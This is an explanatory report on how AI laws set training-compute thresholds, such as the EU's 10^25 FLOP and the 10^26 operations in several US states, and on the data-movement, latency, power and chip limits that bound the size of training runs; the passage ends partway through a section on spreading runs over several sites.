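# Physical limits on the size of AI training runs and what they mean for regulating compute

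## What is a training compute threshold, and where do the laws set it?

A training compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law or regulation, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on legal duties. The computation counted is the arithmetic that computers perform while the model learns, before the public uses it. A developer that crosses the threshold may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, publish safety documents, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold, and laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois set one ten times higher.

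Lawmakers chose these thresholds while training compute was growing about fourfold a year, a rate that Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, trace back to 2010. That pace cannot continue indefinitely, because chips, electricity, money and the speed of moving data between processors all limit the size of a single training run. The effect of a slowdown on the laws depends on how developers count training compute and what the thresholds are for.

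### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds the model data, measures how far off its prediction was, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the cycle many times. The whole process is called a training run. Each arithmetic step in it, such as a multiplication or addition, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP (floating-point is a format computers use to store numbers with fractional parts). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model.

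FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The Institute for Law & AI's article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week. At that rate, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the amount by ten.

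Developers train models in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Fine-tuning then adapts it with smaller, more specialised data sets. In reinforcement learning, a procedure scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and they knew of only one model, a small one, that had gone above about 14%. They recommended counting only pretraining, because the later stages added little to the total and the research linking compute to performance covered only pretraining. Downstream companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so regulators who counted fine-tuning would have to keep remeasuring it. The EU and all three American states nevertheless count the later stages. The two definitions give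 similar totals only while those stages use little compute compared with pretraining.

There are two usual ways to calculate the total, and the European Commission (2025) includes both in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and for those only the active part counts. A model with one trillion parameters and 58 trillion training tokens would need about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

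The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a cluster's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, has a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it does 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s of useful work. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the trillion-parameter model above. The run would pass the EU's threshold on the third day and the American states' threshold on the twenty-ninth.

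Both formulas are approximations, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method of measurement exists. They do not think the details are critical as long as compute grows fourfold a year, since a model that falls slightly below a threshold will soon have a successor far above it. But if leading developers' runs stopped growing at a size near a threshold, the difference between 35% and 40% utilisation could determine whether a law applied.

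### Limits, thresholds and caps

A limit is the largest training run that physics, engineering or resources allow. A threshold is an amount of compute that a developer may exceed if it meets the legal duties that doing so triggers. A cap is an amount that a law, treaty or agreement forbids anyone to exceed. Suppose the largest feasible run were 10^29 FLOP (all the numbers here are invented). Under a threshold of 10^26, a company could lawfully train a model with 10^28 FLOP if it filed the required reports and ran the required tests. A cap of 10^27 would make the same run illegal, whatever precautions the company took.

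The literature does not always distinguish these terms (Heim and Koessler introduce thresholds as "limits"). This matters because evidence that a huge run is physically possible has no direct bearing on whether a law should permit it. The AI Act and the state laws set thresholds but no caps. Caps appear in proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), for example, describes one under which chips would halt after a set number of operations.

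The laws set fixed thresholds, such as 10^25 FLOP. A relative threshold, for instance one tenth of the largest run so far, would rise as training runs grew. As long as the largest runs keep growing, a fixed threshold falls further below them every year.

Researchers have tried to work out when the growth in training compute must end. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites a 2018 analysis, which estimated that the trend at the time could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, and a 2022 replication with better data, which extended that to somewhere between 2030 and 2040. The estimates vary widely because they depend on spending and on how fast chips improve.

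### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for using compute as a trigger starts with the correlation between training compute and performance. As compute rises, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls along fairly smooth curves called scaling laws. Practical abilities also improve, though less predictably. The Institute for Law & AI's article gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Small versions scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. The article argues that such scoring is often right, since a user of a calculation cares whether the answer is correct. Either way, a regulator who wants to catch unfamiliar abilities early has a reason to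 look at the largest runs first.

Other measures track risk more closely than compute does, so correlation with risk is not enough reason to choose compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that direct tests of what a model can do are one such measure, but these tests are hard to carry out well and can't be run until a model exists. The number of users is another candidate, but it is unknown before release. The advantage of compute is that a developer can know before a training run begins whether the law will apply, because it has to plan its chips and schedule in advance.

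Compute also costs money, so a high enough threshold exempts universities, small companies and individual researchers, and the burden falls on firms that can afford it. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is harder to evade than many legal triggers, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under it will generally end up with a weaker model.

Outsiders can in principle check the figure too. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the customer's data or code. But Ansari found that the EU and US regimes relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to verify them.

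Heim and Koessler treat compute as a first filter, not a measure of danger, as does the Institute for Law & AI. They argue that crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to evaluate it, and that precautions should then depend more on the results of that evaluation than on the FLOP count. Heim and Koessler were partly responding to the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who had questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds would quickly become obsolete. Their defence works for a filter, which can tolerate some harmless models above the threshold. It is weaker on dangerous models below the threshold, which become more numerous as algorithms improve. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research that found algorithmic progress in language models was equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that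 rate, after three years a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that once required 1.6 × 10^26.

### The numbers in law

| Instrument | Threshold | Revenue test for the fuller duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | In force, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
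| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with major duties from 2028 |

The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model falls under the strictest rules for general-purpose models, those that can handle many kinds of task. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act reserves these rules for models "with systemic risk". A model falls into that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, and the fixed compute threshold serves as a shortcut for applying it.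 According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the law presumes high-impact capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's guidelines allow a provider to dispute the presumption, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider in the class must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million,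 according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act itself. The article names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible grounds, but does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms make smaller runs more capable, which favours a lower threshold, while cheaper compute brings less wealthy developers over the threshold, which favours a higher one.

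Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP, the American figure. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) revised the AI Act that summer but left the threshold unchanged.

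In the United States, the figure of 10^26 goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to notify the government of current or planned work on models above that threshold, describe how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of safety tests. A separate reporting rule covered computing clusters with fast networking and set its threshold at a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, exactly the peak speed of the 100,000-chip cluster in the worked example. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. While the order was in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

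The state's second attempt, SB 53, became law. The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run intended to exceed that number. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

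New York's original RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test for compute costs above $100 million, rather than California's revenue test (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that closely tracks the Californian law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended version has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law, but it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

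Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when the governor signed its law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition and adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three similar laws as a de facto national standard.

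No state agency has the European Commission's power to change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition so that it still covers models at the frontier, but any change needs a new act of the legislature. Under the law, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler claimed largely the same advantages for compute, so any replacement would be judged on the criteria where compute is strongest.

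No federal compute threshold is in force. Cooley describes the California and New York laws as a state-led approach that developed without federal legislation. The Trump administration has pressed for one comprehensive federal law instead of a patchwork of state laws.

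## How does moving data between chips limit the size of a training run?

A developer cannot make a training run as large as it likes by buying more chips, because utilisation, one of the factors in the hardware formula for training compute, depends on the number of chips. Chips working on the same run have to exchange results constantly, and the more chips there are, the less arithmetic each one does between exchanges. Beyond a certain number of chips, they spend much of their time waiting, and beyond a larger number, extra chips add nothing.

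In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated both sizes for the chips and methods of the time. They calculated that utilisation in a three-month run starts to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 200 times the American states' threshold. Above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a run cannot finish in three months however many chips the developer buys. Both figures depend heavily on how much data a model can usefully process at once, and research since 2024 has changed estimates of that amount.

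### Splitting one run between chips

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens by large tables of parameters (matrices) and passes the result to the next layer. Each round of training, called a step, uses a batch of several million tokens or more. The chips work forward through the layers to make predictions, then backward to calculate the gradient, which is the set of corrections to the parameters.

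Some of this work has to happen in order. The second layer needs the output of the first, and the second training step needs the parameters produced by the first. Within those constraints, developers can divide the work in four ways.

Data parallelism divides each batch among several groups of chips, each of which holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the tokens. Once per step, the groups add their gradients together so that every copy gets the same update. Each group has to receive about two numbers per parameter in every step, almost regardless of how many groups there are. For a given batch size, doubling the number of groups therefore halves the arithmetic each one does but barely changes the amount of data it has to receive.

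Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across chips. Each chip multiplies by its own slice, and the chips combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, in both the forward and the backward pass. No other method needs such frequent communication, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism among chips with very fast connections, such as NVLink inside an eight-chip Nvidia server. Using four times as many slices cuts each chip's arithmetic to a quarter but its traffic only to half.

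Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a set of consecutive layers. Each group passes its intermediate results for each token to the next, which takes little traffic, but later groups sit idle until the first results reach them. Developers reduce the idle time by splitting the batch into small pieces that follow one another through the layers. With 8 groups and 32 pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle 18% of the time. Better schedules can eliminate the idle time, but they need roughly twice as many pieces as groups, and smaller pieces cause other problems inside the chip.

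Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing mechanism sends each token to one or a few of them. These models are "sparse" because each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, while a "dense" model uses all of them for every token. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so in every layer each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts.

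Large runs combine several methods of dividing the work among chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Falcon-180B's developers divided the data 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, for a total of 4,096 chips. Combining methods keeps total traffic between chips down, but traffic still grows faster than arithmetic as the cluster grows.

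The same thing happens inside each chip. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* numbers on a side takes about 2*d*^3 operations and moves about 3*d*^2 numbers to and from memory. Halving the side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data moved only to a quarter. An H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100, can do about 600 low-precision operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the matrices must be roughly 900 numbers on a side to keep the chip from sitting idle while data moves to and from memory.

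### The estimate of 2 × 10^28 FLOP

Testing these limits directly would take millions of chips, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the best way to divide a run of a given size. In the baseline case, the run lasts three months on H100s, with NVLink inside each server and a slower network, InfiniBand, between servers. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding about how to divide compute between parameters and data. The batch is about 4 million tokens for a dense model the size of GPT-3 and grows with the sixth root of training compute. The number of layers grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.27. The simulation assumes that chips never fail and that every expert receives the same number of tokens, so its results are optimistic.

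Suppose a developer wants a training run 100 times larger. Under the Chinchilla law, the run needs ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and finishing in the same three months takes 100 times the chips. The batch grows only 2.2-fold, so there are 4.6 times as many steps and each step must finish 4.6 times faster. Each chip does about a fifth as much arithmetic per step, and the work is split into thinner slices. At some point, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

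Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put that point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. In their simulation of dense models, the limit was 3 × 10^27 FLOP with Nvidia's 2017 V100, 3 × 10^28 with the A100 and 2 × 10^28 with the H100. The newer H100 has a lower limit than the A100 because its server does arithmetic about three times as fast, while the network between servers is only twice as fast. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would take about 2.6 million H100s three months at full speed.

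A developer could still scale up a training run further by accepting lower chip utilisation. When network speed is the constraint, utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, which is the worse case, eight times as many chips would do about four times as much work.

Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in around three years, starting from a largest known run of about 5 × 10^25 in 2024 and growth of four to five times a year. (Those figures actually give about four years.)

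### The latency wall

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second, and a developer can increase the total by buying more chips and more cables. Latency is the delay before even a tiny message arrives or a tiny calculation finishes, and more equipment doesn't shorten it. Because layers and steps have to happen in order, these delays add up:

steps = training tokens ÷ batch size

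minimum time = steps × layers × delay per layer, forward and backward

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices. They allowed about as much again for the network, for a total of 9 microseconds per multiplication. Distance within a building accounts for only a small part of this, since light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in one microsecond. Each layer in their simplified model needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so each layer takes at least 36 microseconds. With 100 layers, a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

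These unavoidable delays are negligible for runs near the legal thresholds. A model trained on 58 trillion tokens, like the trillion-parameter example in the previous section, would take 14.5 million steps with batches of 4 million tokens. The delays would total about 14.5 hours in a 100-day run.

The wall is the training run size at which the delays fill the whole schedule. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.16 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds. At 4 million tokens per step, the model trains on 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough data for about 430 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run uses 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI did the same calculation with 120 layers and also got about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

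A run at the wall would need nearly three billion H100s even if all of them ran at full speed, but most would be idle most of the time. Keeping them busy requires sending the batch through the layers in pieces, which roughly triples the minimum time per training step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, with these longer steps, latency alone starts to reduce utilisation at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

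The position of the wall is far less certain than the derivation might suggest. For a dense model, it follows this rule:

largest run ∝ (batch size × run length ÷ (layers × delay))^2

Doubling the batch size or halving the delay raises the wall fourfold, because the wall depends on the square of the batch size divided by the delay. Doubling the length of the run has the same effect, and the next section covers what limits that length. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their closed-form estimates accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100.

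A developer could also get past the wall by training a large model on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, which reduces the number of steps. The model would be worse than a smaller one trained with the same compute, so Epoch AI doesn't consider this a plausible solution. The calculation assumes that every step starts from fully updated parameters, so its limit wouldn't apply to a method that relaxed this requirement.

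### Larger batches

Larger batches help up to a point, since a run with twice the batch size needs half the steps for the same number of tokens. Each batch is a sample of the data that the chips use to estimate the best direction in which to change the parameters. Once the estimate is precise enough, more data per step adds little. The critical batch size is roughly the size at which this happens.

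Definitions of it vary. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use this relation between batch size and the tokens needed to reach a given pretraining loss:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, the model needs twice the minimum number of tokens. A developer can train in fewer steps by using a larger batch and more compute, but even an infinitely large batch would only halve the number of steps needed at the critical batch size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines the critical batch size more strictly, as the point where training takes 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict.

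The limits on run size depend on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's sixth-root rule came from a 2018 theory that ties the critical batch size to the model's loss. Zhang and colleagues tested its growth directly by training models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with many batch sizes and counting the steps each needed to reach the same loss. The critical batch size rose roughly as the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47, but barely changed when the models were larger and the amount of data stayed the same. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, found an exponent of about 0.5 using a different set-up and models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. In the scaling law from *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), the number of steps to a target loss likewise depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size.

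Under the Chinchilla law, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so these results imply that the critical batch size grows with about the fourth root of compute. Over many factors of ten in compute, the difference between a fourth root and a sixth root becomes substantial. When Epoch AI used Zhang and colleagues' rule in the simulation, the fall in utilisation came at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28.

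Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried a rule from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which batch size grows with about the cube root of compute. Under this rule, utilisation held steady up to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, and the latency wall moved to as much as 3 × 10^36 FLOP. A run that large would use more energy than the world uses in a year. The two researchers considered the rule rather optimistic, and the later measurements support their view. Bergsma and colleagues concluded that batch size depends on the amount of data rather than directly on compute.

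Other measurements suggest that growth may level off. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) resumed training two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from copies saved at various points in training. They trained from each copy for 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes to find the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. This limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens per batch. They also found that the quantity used in the 2018 theory underestimated the true critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, which weakens the case for the sixth-root rule. If batches stopped growing at 17 million tokens while models kept getting deeper at the assumed rate, the latency wall would fall to about 8 × 10^30 FLOP.

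Still, the pattern suggests that developers can easily save steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them as training proceeds. Merrill and colleagues did this with the 1-billion-parameter model and reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. In the latency formula, that reduction raises the wall threefold. Developers have since used the method with batches larger than 17 million tokens. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a run in which the batch for a sparse 23-billion-parameter model grew from 1 million to about 25 million tokens.

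#### Better optimisers

The plateau may also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. The standard optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while newer ones such as Muon and SOAP treat each matrix as a whole. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph were unsure whether more elaborate optimisers would ever be practical for the largest runs, but noted that they might greatly increase critical batch sizes.

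Muon has since become practical. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, reported that Muon needed fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and that this relative advantage did not shrink as batches grew. Essential AI tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon's critical batch size was equal to or larger than AdamW's, though on a model of only 320 million parameters.

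In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia trained sparse models of up to 72 billion parameters on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP stayed stable and efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. The 72-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with Muon and batches of 50 million tokens than with AdamW and 25 million. There were some signs of diminishing returns, as a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon scored slightly lower on coding tests with batches of 75 million tokens than with 50 million. These runs used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, a small fraction of a frontier run.

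DeepSeek has used Muon at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active per token, trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million. By the usual formula, its pretraining took just under 10^25 FLOP. The largest batches were more than 20 times the 4 million tokens behind the original estimate of the wall. This doesn't prove that such batches waste no data, because a developer may choose a batch above the critical size to save time.

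On this evidence, training runs can probably exceed 2 × 10^28 FLOP before utilisation has to fall, and Epoch AI's alternative estimate of 3 × 10^30 FLOP seems closer to the limit. That estimate is still an extrapolation, because under Zhang and colleagues' rule a run of that size would need batches of more than 300 million tokens, at least three times the largest in these experiments.

### Sparser and shallower models

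Sparsity helps with batch size because each expert processes only part of the batch. In an example from Khona and colleagues, a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert handles about 3% of the batch. Only the parts of the model that every token passes through have to process all of it.

A sparse model also does less arithmetic per step than a dense one with the same total number of parameters, so a fixed number of steps adds up to less training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that a model that uses one parameter in *E* can take batches larger by a factor of the square root of *E*. In their latency formula, the larger batches then exactly offset the reduced arithmetic, so sparsity raises the wall only if batches can grow faster than that. For a run like DeepSeek's, their rule gives a batch of about 43 million tokens. The actual maximum was 2.2 times that, which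 would raise the wall nearly fivefold.

The other algorithmic remedy is to make models wider instead of deeper. Chips can work on different parts of a wide layer at the same time, but they have to go through the layers one by one. A model with half the layers and the same number of parameters would have a latency wall four times higher. Epoch AI estimates that the wall would rise by many orders of magnitude if depth stopped growing while batches kept getting larger.

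It is unclear how much worse a shallower model would perform. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred their rule for depth from the models in the Chinchilla study, whose designers had not tested whether those shapes were the best ones. In an encouraging result, Zhang and colleagues found that a 151-million-parameter model enlarged fourfold responded to larger batches in the same way whether they widened it or added layers. But this is far from proof that a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters could perform adequately with 100 layers, and in 2025 Bergsma and colleagues still listed depth as a topic for further study.

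### Faster hardware

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. The table shows the run size at which utilisation starts to fall, with Epoch AI's figure for data-based batch growth alongside theirs.

| Change from the H100 baseline | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
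| Shorter delays and NVLink speed everywhere | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Shorter delays and unlimited network speed | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |
| Batch size grows with data (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 × 10^30 | – |
| Batch size grows with the cube root of compute (DeepSeek) | 3 × 10^33 | – |

Shortening delays or speeding up networks alone raises the limit only a little, because the one left unchanged becomes the bottleneck. Doing both raises the limit for dense models more than a thousandfold.

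Networks have become faster. Nvidia's NVL72 systems connect 72 chips by NVLink instead of eight, though this is still far from the simulated case in which NVLink connects every chip in the cluster. Developers have also found ways to rely less on the network. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the software processes a layer's experts in small groups, so that data for the next group moves while the chips work on the current one. DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of network speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion FLOP/s of computing speed, and that a faster network would add little. At its low-precision peak, an H100 would need about 325 gigabytes per second, roughly six times what InfiniBand supplies per chip in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline.

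This technique doesn't move the latency wall, because it works by overlapping delays with arithmetic, and near the wall each chip has too little arithmetic per layer to cover the delays.

Epoch AI found that between 2017 and 2024 the latency of communication between chips improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is perhaps the most that anything like present technology allows, since communication between chips would then take only a few times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory. A cut of that size would raise the latency limit on a training run a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10^33 FLOP. Developers would probably run out of money before reaching it, since even 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

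## How do power, chips, money, data and time limit the size of a training run?

Developers will probably run short of electricity, chips or money long before communication delays between chips stop training runs from growing. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated how large a run each resource could support by 2030. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get 10% to 40% of the available AI chips or data-centre power.

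| Resource | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a US multi-site network | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 2,000 times the American states' threshold, would likely be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first and chips second. This was a forecast of what developers could do if they chose to pay for it, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check parts of it.

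### Power

Every operation takes energy, so the power supply determines how many chips can run at once. Take a site with 1 gigawatt (GW) for its computers, slightly more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as an H100, and draws 1.4 kilowatts together with its share of the server. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, the site can do this much training:

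1 GW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 714,000 chips

714,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

Newer chips do more arithmetic with the same power. The largest operating AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its computers have 1.25 GW of power and the capacity of 1.475 million H100s, according to the 27 November revision in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). That is 1.18 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, which raises the result for 1 GW over 100 days to about 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The whole site could do 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would roughly double these totals if utilisation stayed the same.

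The 2024 forecast gave higher figures per gigawatt because it allowed for six years of progress. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of the time, with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts (MW) including cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit training to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times as much as Llama used, or 6 GW.

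Chip efficiency is improving faster than in that forecast. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion, a Meta site due for completion in 2028, will run 5.24 million H100-equivalents on 2.06 GW. That is 3.6 times as much computing capacity per gigawatt as in the H100 example, close to the fourfold gain expected by 2030. Hyperion could do 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which is already within the forecast range for a single campus.

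The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which includes planned sites only once construction has started, is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin. It is projected to reach 2.26 GW in 2028, less than half of the 5 GW at the upper end of the forecast. The list's power figures are all estimates, and about one in five is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

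Epoch AI calculated that power would cost only about 40% as much as chips in 2030, even if developers had to pay for new gas-fired power stations. Getting the power to data centers on time is harder than paying for it. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transmission lines take about ten. When Epoch AI published its forecast, new American power plants were waiting five years on average for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the companies behind the largest proposed campuses, which would need several gigawatts each, plan to build and run their own off-grid supply.

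#### Spreading a run over several sites

A developer can also split a training run across data centres in different places, each with its own grid connection. With data parallelism between the sites, they need to exchange gradients only once per step. Developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

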